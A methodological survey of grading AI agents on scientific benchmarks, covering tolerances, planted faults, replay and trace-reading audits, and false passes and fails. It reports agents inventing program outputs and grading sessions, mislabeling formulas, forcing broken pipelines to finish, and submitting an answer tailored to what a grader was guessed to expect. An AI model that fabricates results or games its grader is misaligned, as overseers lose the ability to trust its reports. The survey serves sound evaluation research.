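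Answers that are lists need a tolerance too. To score a set of cell types, Workman and colleagues divide the number of labels that the answer and the reference share by the number that appear in either. Some tasks require a score of at least 0.5. If the reference contains two cell types, an answer passes if it names only one of them, or if it names both and adds two wrong ones. This threshold may be reasonable when several sets of labels are defensible, but the evaluator should look at such borderline answers before settling on it.

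### Expert judgment and sensitivity tests

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, asked agents to rebuild seven stages of an analysis of fly behavior, from tracking flies in video to statistical tests. They worked with scientists in the field to set a separate tolerance for each stage, considering how much valid solutions vary and how much an error would harm later stages.

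Some stages had human labels, so the agent's accuracy could be compared with that of the scientists' own software. An agent's program for recognizing walking passed if its accuracy was at least 95 percent of the existing program's. Other stages had only the scientists' output, and the test measured the agent's distance from it. For most of the computed behavior features, for example, the average difference could be no more than 1 percent of the feature's standard deviation. Where possible, it is safer to compare both the agent's output and the software's output with human labels, because an agent that outperforms the software gets credit for it.

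Horstmann and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the tolerances, and reported that reasonable changes made little difference. This test takes little work because the evaluator only has to regrade stored answers. If a small change in tolerance reverses the ranking of two models, the ranking is not reliable. Stable results can still be wrong. In the example with a reference of 100, widening the tolerance from 4.5 to 5.5 raises the pass rate only from 93 to 99 percent for the wrong setting and from 1 to 7 percent for the defensible convention.

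Horstmann and colleagues suggest another approach that they did not use: have two scientists do the same task independently, and base the tolerance on the difference between their answers. This could reveal a convention the evaluator overlooked, but two people may be too few. If specialists are evenly split between two conventions, a pair will agree half the time, while a group of five will all agree only about 6 percent of the time. If only a fifth of specialists use the second convention, even a group of five will miss it about a third of the time. When experts disagree, the evaluator should find out why before widening the tolerance, because one of them may have made a mistake.

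The fly study shows how easily such mistakes get into a benchmark. Agents kept failing on certain recordings, which turned out to have flipped reference coordinates. They also kept failing on two features whose criteria were too strict. The reference for the statistical tests excluded some of the data, which the instructions did not mention. Horstmann and colleagues removed this exclusion so that agents would not lose credit for failing to guess it.

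A tolerance can also be too loose. Horstmann and colleagues criticize a cell-counting task in ScienceAgentBench, an earlier benchmark, for allowing an average error of 30 cells when some images contained as few as 9. A program that reported no cells in a 9-cell image would be off by only 9.

Testing the same workflow on many cases makes lucky passes less likely, because a wrong setting that shifts the result by 3 percent in one system may shift it by 12 percent in another. For most stages, Horstmann and colleagues gave the agent a few recordings, then ran its code on a much larger set, typically 44. They awarded a full pass only if about 95 percent of the test cases met the criterion. The agent has to submit working code as well as an answer, but this approach comes close to testing whether the method holds up on comparable cases, which is part of what makes a run sound.

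### Checking that wrong analyses fail

A tolerance that covers every valid method may also accept wrong ones. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark of 129 problems in genomics and related fields, was tested for both errors. Each problem has 3 to 13 decisions at which a plausible wrong choice would change the answer. Li and Ho first check that reasonable alternatives, such as slightly different cutoffs for bad data, lead to the same verdict. Then they make the plausible mistakes on purpose and confirm that the resulting answers fall clearly outside the tolerance.

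Li and Ho simulate all their data, so they can adjust a problem until the right and wrong analyses give clearly different answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks built on historical data, where whether an answer is marked correct may depend on which of two defensible cutoffs the agent chose.

In one problem about carrier screening for an inherited disease, the agent estimates the chance that a person with a negative test is still a carrier, and then the risk that a couple will conceive an affected child. The correct values are 0.0396 and 0.00277. An agent would get a wrong answer if it counted misleading readings as carriers, used one detection rate for everyone when the test works less well for some ancestries, or averaged only over partners who have taken the test. The grader requires all five requested numbers to be within tolerance.

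For simulated data, Li and Ho set the reference value to the one that the correct analysis recovers from the data, not the one they put into the simulation. The two can differ by chance. If a simulated coin has a 0.50 probability of landing heads but lands heads 54 times in 100, the best estimate from the data is 0.54. An agent that reports 0.54 has done the analysis correctly, but a tight tolerance around 0.50 would reject it.

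Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found faults that the designers had missed. In a problem about mixed ancestry, the reference method assigned each stretch of DNA entirely to one population. A reviewer said it was also defensible to weight each stretch by its probability of coming from each population, so Li and Ho changed the grader to accept that approach too. In another problem, the reference implemented a standard statistical method incorrectly, and they corrected it. In other cases, they kept the grader unchanged and added the missing convention to the instructions.

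Planted mistakes cover only the errors that designers think of, and agents may make others. The approach also works best when designers can change the data. With real data, a serious mistake may shift the answer by less than experts ordinarily differ, and then no tolerance will separate the two. If evaluators drop every such problem, the benchmark will be easier to grade but will contain fewer of the small, hidden errors that occur in real research.

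### A procedure to follow before running any model

1. Decide what the answer is for and how large an error would matter. Express the tolerance in a quantity that reflects this, such as a reaction energy instead of a total energy.
2. Repeat the reference calculation several times to measure its scatter, using runs no longer than the agent will have time for.
3. Ask several specialists to do the task independently, with the same instructions and files as the agent and without seeing the reference value. Five will usually reveal an evenly split convention, but may miss a rarer one.
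4. Find the cause of every disagreement. Correct mistakes in the reference. Where specialists follow different conventions, either name one in the task or accept a separate narrow range for each.
5. Set the tolerance to cover the sound answers and their scatter. If this makes it wider than the error that would matter, ask a more specific question or use longer runs.
6. Make the likely mistakes on purpose, such as a wrong spin state, an unsuitable force field or a skipped step, and grade the results. Also grade an answer of zero and any value that an agent could copy from the instructions. The share of planted mistakes that pass is not an estimate of *a*, because agents will make some mistakes more often than others.
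7. If a serious mistake passes, add a second quantity or more test cases and repeat step 6. If it still passes, mark the task as one that needs process grading.
8. Record the tolerance and the reasons for it, along with a narrower and a wider alternative. Once the models have run, report their scores under all three.

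## Checking passing runs for wrong workflows

An unsound run can produce an answer inside even a carefully chosen tolerance. This can happen in at least five ways.

A run with a wrong workflow may pass because two errors cancel. For example, an agent might compare the heat released by burning butane and isobutane, and use the wrong spin state for oxygen both times. Each result is too high by about 250 kilocalories per mole, but the difference between them is correct because the two fuels have the same chemical formula and so consume the same amount of oxygen. The requested quantity may also be insensitive to the mistake. A thermostat, for instance, keeps a simulation's temperature near the set value even if the force field is wrong. Finally, the tolerance may be wider than the error.

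An agent may also pass by recalling or guessing the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted a gene from a dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and received full credit from the benchmark.

A method may work only in the conditions the evaluator tested. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied agents that used such methods to get results that looked correct and defended those results with wrong physics. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

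### Eulig's particle-detector study

Eulig gave a coding agent a Geant4 simulation of a single light detector embedded in ice. Geant4 is a standard program for modeling particles as they pass through matter. Fast charged particles in ice emit flashes called Cherenkov light, and the agent had to find out whether the photons' arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. The short piece of track whose light points at the detector produces a sharp burst of early photons, followed by a thin tail of late ones. An electron starts a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that captures this difference is the early fraction:

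*f*(*W*) = (photons arriving less than *W* after the first photon) / (all photons in the event)

It works best with a window *W* of about 1 nanosecond. Eulig tried four prompts that gave the agent different amounts of help. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts, or episodes, with each prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one. The last two columns count the episodes with a correct answer and a wrong mechanism.

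| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open-ended | The question and the simulator, with a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 meters | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B, guided | Fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 meters, and five required steps, including a challenge to its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C, formula given | The definition of the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
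| D, misleading background | Two measures to compare, and a false statement that electrons have the higher early fraction | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

A run meets Eulig's coding rule if its answer holds but its explanation fails. The answer holds if someone can reproduce the claimed result by re-running the agent's method on the agent's data at the distances the agent presented as evidence. The explanation fails if the agent's own data contradict it or if the agent states a general rule after testing only one or two distances. An agent that recommends a measure, such as counting photons, without explaining why it works cannot meet the coding rule.

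This exclusion affects how to read the counts. Seven of the 28 episodes offered no explanation, and in another seven the prompt supplied the formula. Of the remaining 14, seven had a correct answer but a wrong mechanism, six had no fault in either the answer or the explanation, and one had an unsupported explanation and a result that did not hold up. An evaluator who only re-ran the analyses would therefore have passed seven of the eight episodes with bad explanations. Claude's zero under the guided prompt is also less reassuring than it looks, because four of those five agents did not explain their final measures.

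### Why the relative time window looked right

Three of the five open-ended Claude agents saw that early light matters, but mistakenly counted the photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time range instead of in a fixed window. At 10 meters this gave an average of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, a clear separation. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst. On the same events, a fixed window of 1 nanosecond gives the opposite order, 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

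The relative window mostly reflected the number of photons in an event. At 10 meters a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14, and the more photons an event has, the more likely it is that one arrives very late. Suppose most of an event's photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds. If the last one arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the range ends at 5 and may leave out many of them. If one photon arrives at 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter ends at 50 and includes almost all of them.

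At 25 meters both kinds of event had about four photons, so this effect disappeared and both fractions were 0.51. In a larger pooled sample the order reversed, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons. The method would have passed a benchmark that tested it only at 10 meters.

The agents had noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims to the distances where the method worked, but they were wrong about why it worked.

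### The regime-shift and recomputation checks

Eulig proposes two checks for such cases. In the regime-shift check, the evaluator works out what the agent's explanation predicts at a nearby setting that the agent did not use as evidence. The prediction must have a direction, such as a larger spread for muons than for electrons. The evaluator then looks up the result at that setting or runs one more simulation. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone accepts it.

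One Claude agent, given the misleading background, rejected the false statement about electrons. It then chose the standard deviation of the arrival times as its best measure, and explained that geometry spreads a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. If so, muons and electrons should differ greatly on this measure at 10 meters, but the agent's own table lists 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

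The recomputation check reanalyzes the same data with a measure already known to be good, as when recomputing with the fixed window reveals the flaw in the relative one. The evaluator must know a correct measure in advance, so this check suits benchmarks and replications but not new research. The regime-shift check, by contrast, requires only the agent's claim and a simulator that can be trusted at the new setting.

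The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven cases and recomputation flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after coding the episodes, so this result does not estimate how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions are correct at every setting tested.

The checks can also raise false alarms. At 25 meters there are so few photons that the fixed window put electrons ahead of muons in 11 of 26 single runs of 50 events. An evaluator who used one such run for a regime-shift check would have flagged a correct explanation about 40 percent of the time. One of Eulig's four flags rests partly on this kind of noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the standard deviation a robust measure even though the order reversed in its own run at 25 meters. The pooled data show the original order at that distance but a near tie at 10 meters, so the agent's general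 rule was still wrong. The evaluator should choose a setting where a correct method gives a clear result, and simulate enough events to see it.

### How much weight the study can bear

Eulig claims only that this failure exists, and the sample supports no more than that. The 20 Claude episodes are not a random sample, because the rate of this failure depends heavily on the prompt. Even if they were, 4 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 44 percent. The Gemini models also ran in a different harness, so the difference under the guided prompt could be due to the model or the harness. All three models are older than the current ones.

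Eulig coded the episodes alone after they had finished. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website gives 4 of 8 cross-model episodes, but the full paper gives 3 of 8. The difference is probably the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode under the open-ended prompt, in which the model claimed near-complete separation at 10 meters although its own data showed almost none. The paper classes this as a detectable failure because the answer was wrong too. With only eight episodes, reclassifying one changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a second coder would have been valuable.

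The finding about the relative window is stronger than the overall counts because anyone can repeat the calculations behind it with the released data, and three agents made the same mistake independently. The study covers one question in one simulator, so how often similar mistakes happen in chemistry or biology is unknown. The logic of the regime-shift check applies to any simulation that an evaluator can run under new conditions.

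### Running the model's program

A model may report a number it did not calculate. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore ignored the number the model reported. Their benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, contains 436 problems from 13 textbooks on atmospheric and environmental science. The model must write a program, which the evaluators run in an isolated process. They grade the program's output with a tolerance of 5 percent, and every requested quantity must pass. Sixteen configurations of nine models scored between 41.1 and 97.6 percent.

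Ran and colleagues also gave models 670 questions from an older benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, both as multiple choice with four options and as problems with no options. After a correction for lucky guesses, models scored 20 to 39 points higher on the multiple-choice form. Without the questions that had faulty answer keys, the gap was still 12 to 27 points. One cause, visible in the responses, is that models often calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option.

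To find invented calculations, Ran and colleagues searched responses for statements that a program had run and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated reviewers screened these, and two specialists then confirmed ten as fabrications, eight by ClimateGPT models and two by Qwen-3.6-27B.

In one run, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct program and then added a made-up grading session in which the answer was 1.5 million. The run passed because the program returned the right answer, 0.000005. A grader who relied on the reported number would have failed it. In another run, Qwen listed nine values and wrote that its code had produced them. When the evaluators ran the code, the results differed from the seventh digit on, so the model had predicted the output instead of observing it.

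In an example from AtmosSci-Bench, an invented calculation led to a false pass. A model described the output of a program that calculates how fast water soaks into soil, but it had not run any code. The program's formula was reversed, so running it would have given a different value. The number the model described matched the correct option, so the benchmark scored it as correct.

Ran and colleagues found no invented executions by frontier models, but they searched only for certain phrases in the final responses, so their count of ten is a minimum. On the longer tasks in MDGYM, Kumar and colleagues found fabricated answers in 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's failed runs and 6 percent of GPT 5.5's. Evaluators should therefore check strong models for fabrication too.

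Running the program proves that it produced the number, but not that its method was right. One problem gave a heat flux averaged over a layer of air and asked for a quantity that depends on the flux at the surface, which was twice as large. GPT-5.5 correctly labeled the given flux as a layer average in a comment, then used it in the formula as if it were the surface value. The result was 2.80 meters per second instead of the correct 3.53.

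That problem was one of 67 traps, in which Ran and colleagues changed a single condition so that the usual method no longer applied. The rate at which a model failed a trap after solving the original problem ranged from 3 to 36 percent across nine configurations. These failures show that the models had not checked whether the usual method still applied. The original passes are still valid, because the method was correct for those problems.

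Changing only the numbers in a problem tests whether a model is recalling the original answer. Ran and colleagues did this for 346 problems, and no configuration's score fell significantly, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about two points. On 12 problems, at least two models gave the original answer to the changed question. In one case, twelve models answered 680.5 when the new answer was 741.3. These values are 8 percent apart, so a grader with a 10 percent tolerance would have marked the old answer correct.

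### Faults that an agent cannot repair

An evaluator can also damage the input so badly that no sound answer exists. *FlowBench: separating planning, fault recovery and interpretation in agentic bioinformatics*, a preprint, describes a benchmark by Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs that tests 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one part, they break a pipeline (a fixed series of analysis steps), for example by supplying an empty file or a truncated file of DNA reads. When the fault cannot be fixed, the only correct response is to stop and report it. An unsafe repair makes the pipeline finish even though the data are still invalid.

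In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Cribbs gives rates for five of the models:

| Model | Result on faults that cannot be fixed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% correct refusals, no unsafe repairs |
| o3 | 50% unsafe repairs |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% unsafe repairs |
| o4-mini | 42% unsafe repairs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% unsafe repairs |

A grader that checks only whether the pipeline finished would pass every unsafe repair. Models built for extended reasoning were among the least safe. When asked about finished results, the same models declined every question the evidence could not answer, so a model that declines such questions may still continue a broken analysis.

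The rates are probably imprecise. They are all consistent with 12 attempts per model, in which case one attempt would change a rate by about 8 percentage points. The difference between 42 and 50 percent would then be a single attempt, too small to mean anything, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation for a difference between 0 and 50 percent.

Agents have trouble stopping in other kinds of analysis too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analyses with several stages, some of which produce evidence too flawed to use. Experts reviewed a sample of the work without knowing its scores and estimated that the final reports relied on invalid evidence at 47 percent of these stages (uncertainty range 31 to 61 percent). But an error in the trace did not always reach the report. Of 32 sampled runs that went wrong at such a stage, 17 drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a ruled-out action, and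 the other 15 left out the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted.

### An audit procedure for passes

The cheaper checks below can cover a whole benchmark, and a specialist can then read the traces of a smaller number of passing runs.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without data or tools | Tasks whose answers a model can recall or guess | Mistakes in using the data, and which individual passes came from recall |
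| Replay | Invented outputs, and answers that the submitted code does not produce | Mistakes that repeat, such as a wrong spin state |
| Changed conditions | Recalled answers, errors that cancel by coincidence, and methods that work only in a narrow range | Mistakes that are also harmless in the new conditions |
| Planted faults | Failure to check inputs or to stop | Faults unlike the planted ones, and whether a particular pass was sound |
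| Trace reading by a specialist | Wrong settings, skipped steps and mislabeled methods | Mistakes the specialist doesn't recognize, and whether the answer depended on the recorded work |

Running every task once with the data files removed or the tools switched off, and still asking for an answer, gives a **baseline** pass rate. On 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, Zhang and Li found that Claude agents were right 95 percent of the time with the data and 83 percent without it. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks built from real laboratory records, and neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them when it could not request experiments. A high baseline makes a pass weak evidence that the agent used the data, though it does not prove that the agent ignored the data.

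A **replay** means running the submitted code or input files in a clean environment and comparing the output with the reported answer, allowing for the normal scatter of a simulation. The next step is to change an input that should affect the output and check that it does. Ran and colleagues used this test on their own reference programs to find hard-coded answers and ignored inputs. It would also expose one model's program that accepted the latitude and the Earth's radius but never used either. Recording how much data reached the final step also helps. In the genetics task from *DISCERN*, the two correct pipelines processed 19,086 and 18,580 genetic variants, so a results table based on none would stand out.

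One way to check a passing run is to give the agent a new version of the task in which a sound method leads to a different, known answer. Zhang and Li made one copy of each dataset without the decisive evidence and another with the evidence reversed. They credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence. By this standard, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95 to 41 percent. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, which suggests that prior knowledge had been competing with the data.

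The 41 percent figure may be unfair to some runs. A good biologist who saw a well-known marker gene active in the wrong cells might suspect swapped labels and say so, but a run that keeps its original answer and adds that warning gets no credit. Evaluators should count such warnings separately. They should also check that nothing reveals the change, because during development one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

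Evaluators can plant faults by damaging some inputs beyond repair. They also need intact copies of those inputs, because an agent that refuses every task would otherwise get a perfect score. The faults should include obvious ones and subtle ones, such as a decoy file with a plausible name. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that leading agents completed standard pipelines at high rates but often checked their inputs poorly and chose files on superficial grounds. Crucible's infeasible tasks apply a similar idea in chemistry.

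**Trace reading.** Park and colleagues found that inspecting the simulation script was the only way to catch the silent errors in their tests. A specialist should read the code, inputs and intermediate files before the agent's report, without knowing whether the run passed, and confirm that each essential step happened. In a *SciWorkBench* (2026) task on electron microscope images, agents produced files that looked like the standard output but had not estimated the distortion caused by the microscope or extracted the particles in the standard way.

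The specialist should also compare the formulas with their labels. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem required Turner's coefficients to calculate how far downwind people could smell a gas. In 23 responses the model used Briggs's coefficients instead, and in 21 of those it labeled them as Turner's. The usual result was 0.47 kilometers instead of 0.54, about 14 percent too low. This fell outside the benchmark's tolerance, but would have passed with a tolerance of 15 percent.

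Checking that a report agrees with its own results barely helps a grader tell correct results from incorrect ones. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), the written claims matched the calculated results in 91.8 percent of runs with correct results and 91.0 percent of runs with incorrect ones. With this test alone, the slope, 1 − *a* − *b*, would be 0.008.

Asking an agent to defend its work can make an error harder to catch. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that modeled how a gas deposits material on a surface. One version of the model covered the surface about 200 times too fast, yet the simulation converged and conserved mass almost perfectly. When challenged, the agent defended the wrong model with more sophisticated arguments. A rough independent estimate of the deposition rate would have exposed the error.

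A second AI system can help a specialist find suspicious steps, but it also makes mistakes. In one session of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an auditing agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after a human pointed to a figure that explained the numbers.

Zhang and Li prove that no reader can be certain from a single trace that the answer came from the recorded work. Two agents can leave identical traces on the original data and still respond differently when the data change. If a specialist approves the method but the agent keeps the same answer after the evidence is reversed, the evaluator should record the pass as disputed.

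The specialist should read a random sample of passes as well as those that the other checks flagged. The flagged runs are useful for finding faults in the benchmark, but they will usually be unsound more often than passes as a whole. The random sample gives the share of passes that are false, but to calculate *a*, the evaluator also needs to know how many unsound runs the grader rejected. If 10 of 50 passes are false and 45 of 50 failures are correct, *a* is 10 of the 55 unsound runs, or 18 percent.

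## Checking failing runs for sound workflows

An agent can do good work and still fail, so an evaluator who counts every failure against it will underestimate what it can do. A sound run usually fails for one of five reasons:

1. The reference value depends on a method choice that the task does not mention.
2. The grader accepts one answer where several are valid.
3. The reference value is wrong.
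4. The answer is right but has a different name or format from the reference.
5. The answer falls just outside the tolerance, although the method was reasonable.

The first two often occur together. In *AInsteinBench* (2025), coding agents repair scientific software and tests check each repair. Tests modeled on one developer's repair can reject other valid ones, for example by limiting the number of iterations too strictly.

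Wrong reference values can also be common. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated that about 29 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology questions have wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question.

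Some task writers, trying to keep pass rates low, write graders that reject correct work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, lists this as a major source of faulty graders, which may fail even correct solutions by human experts. To find such faults, the writer of each task explained why GPT-6 Astra's runs had failed, and a second group of reviewers checked the explanations against the traces. Nine of the 168 runs should have passed, and crediting them would raise the pass rate by about 5 percentage points. The true number may be higher, because the task writers reviewed the runs first and already knew what answer they expected.

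### One accepted answer among many in Crucible

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks from 18 published datasets. The tasks range from designing molecules and planning their synthesis to running simulations and identifying compounds from measurements. The models had 75 specialist tools, and rule-based programs graded their answers. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 0.540. None of the 14 was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

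Before running any model, Liu and colleagues confirmed that the grader gave full credit to the reference answer. For one family of molecular simulation tasks, they also required a reference solution that earned full credit on their own system. Only 33 of the 50 candidate tasks met this requirement. Without this check, a perfect agent might have lost credit on some of the other 17.

The check does not help when the reference is only one of several good answers. In the 100 retrosynthesis tasks, the agent works backward from a target molecule to materials a chemist can buy. It may submit up to ten routes, and it gets credit only if one is identical to the route in a patent. The patent records a route that chemists used, but other routes may work as well or better.

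The grader gives zero both to unusable routes and to routes that meet every stated requirement but differ from the patent, so the score does not reflect a large difference in quality. Liu and colleagues distinguished between these two kinds of route. Both DeepSeek models lost more credit on valid routes that differed from the patent than on unusable ones. Three other models, including Ling-3.0-Flash, often submitted unusable routes.

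In one successful run, GLM-5.3-Flash submitted three routes that differed only in the reagent for a single step. The third matched the patent and earned full credit. If the agent had stopped after two, it would have scored zero for almost the same plan.

These valid routes are only candidates for false fails, because they passed automated checks but a chemist might still reject some of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.31 on retrosynthesis, the highest of any model. If all its failed routes were sound, that score would rise to 1, but its overall score would rise only from 0.54 to 0.60, because retrosynthesis makes up less than a tenth of the tasks. The patent rule is therefore a serious problem for claims about synthesis planning but a modest one for the overall score.

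In a related family of 150 tasks, the agent must give the conditions of a reaction, such as its solvent and catalyst. It can submit up to ten sets, but one of them must match everything the source recorded. While preparing the data, Liu and colleagues discarded 52,940 reactions because the source gave conflicting conditions. Some conflicts are probably recording errors, but others suggest that the same reaction works under more than one set of conditions. Mismatched conditions were the most common error in the part of the benchmark on making molecules.

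Some agents also lost credit over format. GLM-5.3 found ten routes for one target, and all passed the route checker. It then retyped the file and closed a bracket too early, so the grader could not read the submission and gave it zero. The zero is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can deliver a usable file, but it is no evidence about the agent's chemistry. In another task, an agent turned a written procedure into a structured list and lost points for including stirring and drying, which the procedure mentions but the reference list omits.

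### Near misses and real errors in Crucible's simulations

In the simulation tasks, about 78 percent of failures are numerical answers outside the tolerance. For most models, more than half of these answers are within twice the tolerance, so doubling it would turn roughly 40 percent or more of a typical model's simulation failures into passes.

Many of these near misses could come from reasonable methods. Most of the simulation tasks allow 5, 10 or 30 minutes of computing time, so the agent often has to use a less accurate method than a chemist would choose without the time limit. In one task, GLM-5.3 combined a slow method on a small scale with a fast one on a larger scale and used 573 of its 600 seconds. Its answer was 0.64 kilocalories per mole from the reference, within the tolerance of 1, but the same sensible plan would have failed with a slightly larger error.

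In other cases, specialists would have to decide whether the method was acceptable. One task asked how much energy a molecule releases on dissolving in water. Two common ways of modeling the water gave −5.54 and −0.54 kilocalories per mole, and the measured value was −5.73. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared both results with a rough estimate from the molecule's vapor pressure and solubility, chose −5.54 and passed. A chemist who trusted the other result would have failed.

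Other failures were plainly the agents' fault. A quantum-chemistry program describes electrons by combining simple mathematical functions from a list called a basis set. A negative ion holds its extra electron loosely, so the list has to include functions that spread far from the atoms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a basis set without these functions to calculate an energy barrier for a reaction with a negative ion. It reported −12.7 kilocalories per mole when the reference was −2.7. The agent identified the weakness only after using up its computing time, although a suitable basis set had been available from the start. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning made the same kind of mistake and reported −14.0. All six of its calculations finished normally, so the error was silent.

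In another task, the software rejected four of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's eight planned calculations because they would have taken too long. The agent noted that the remaining results were not enough, but filled the gap by scaling a correction from a different shape of the molecule. It submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value.

Seven design tasks had requirements that no molecule can meet, so the correct response was to submit nothing. The 14 models still proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied".

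An evaluator should read the trace even when the answer is clearly wrong, because the agent may have done the analysis correctly. In one run that deserved to fail, GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein. It found that the protein had been split across the edge of the simulation box, repaired the data, and got the correct result of at most 0.23 nanometers. It then guessed that the evaluator had not made this repair and submitted the uncorrected result, which reached 2.27 nanometers.

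### BixBench before and after cleaning

*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of biological data analysis with 53 scenarios and 296 questions. Analysts supplied the data and code from real projects. A language model wrote questions based on each finished analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them. An agent gets the data and the question but not the original code, so if the question leaves out a choice made in that code, the agent can make a different, sound choice and be marked wrong.

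The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 17 percent of the questions correctly. *LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI preprint, now calls the benchmark "mostly saturated by current frontier models".

In *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), Phylo, which sells an agent called Biomni Lab, examined why agents still failed about half or more of the questions. Some failures came from real gaps in biological knowledge, such as confusing genes that become more active with genes that become less active. Others came from ambiguous questions, including one that did not specify whether "benign" genetic variants included those labeled "likely benign". In other cases the reference answer was wrong, for instance because the original analyst had fed already adjusted data into a program that expects raw counts.

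Phylo then worked with specialists to produce BixBench-Verified-50, a subset of 50 questions. They removed some faulty questions, and reworded others or corrected their answers. The same four agents scored much higher on the subset:

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | +36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | +35.6 |
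| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | +25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | +22.8 |

These increases don't show how much BixBench had understated the agents, because the 50 questions are not a random sample of the full set and questions with clear answers may also be easier. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *BENCHGUARD* that 17 of the 50 had revised wording, revised answers or both. Those revisions could account for up to 34 percentage points. To measure their effect, Phylo would have to report scores on the same 50 questions before and after revision.

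The gap between the best and worst agents also doubled, from about 14 to 27 points. False fails shrink differences between models, so the formula for grading errors predicts a wider gap when they become rarer. But the gap would also grow if the subset happened to suit Biomni Lab, which gained the most. Phylo published a list of its corrections that others can check, and its commercial interest doesn't show that they were biased. A group with no agent in the comparison should still repeat the exercise.

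Some questions in the subset may still be faulty. In *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, Mirror Physics reports that its competing agent, Axon, scored 92 percent on the subset. On each of three questions, Axon gave the same "wrong" answer in all five attempts, and Mirror Physics suspects that the questions are at fault. One supplies a data file that treats a bacterium as having two copies of its genome instead of one. An agent that uses this file gets the wrong answer, while one that rebuilds the file from the raw data may get the right one.

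The other two questions concern how essential a gene is to a cell's survival. Axon took a more negative score to mean a more essential gene, which is the convention in the source database, but the reference used the opposite convention. Mirror Physics calls this an ambiguity, while Phylo lists misreading the direction of these scores among agents' real gaps in knowledge. Both companies sell agents, so neither is well placed to settle the matter. Axon answered all three questions correctly after Mirror Physics clarified them. This suggests that the wording caused the failures, but the clarification may also have supplied the knowledge the questions were meant to test. Three questions out of 50 account for 6 points, enough to change the order of agents near the top.

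### What an agent no longer has to decide

Tu and colleagues divided Phylo's 17 revisions into 24 separate issues. Three were errors in the reference, and the other 21 were missing or ambiguous instructions. One question originally omitted how flexible a fitted curve should be, and another omitted that the reference analysis adjusted for patients' sex when comparing gene activity in people with and without a disease.

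Adding such details makes the grading fairer, but the agent no longer has to make the choice itself. Some specialists would say that a competent analyst should adjust for sex without being told, in which case the original runs were correctly graded as failures. Phylo tried not to specify details that an expert should be able to supply, though experts will disagree about which those are.

The benchmark's successor, *BixBench3*, removes much more of this choice. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) ask agents to reproduce 138 data files from 20 published studies, with instructions that specify the tools, settings and filters to use. They specify these because a valid alternative method could otherwise receive a low score. The test therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a long analysis, but not whether it can plan one. It also inherits any errors in the original studies.

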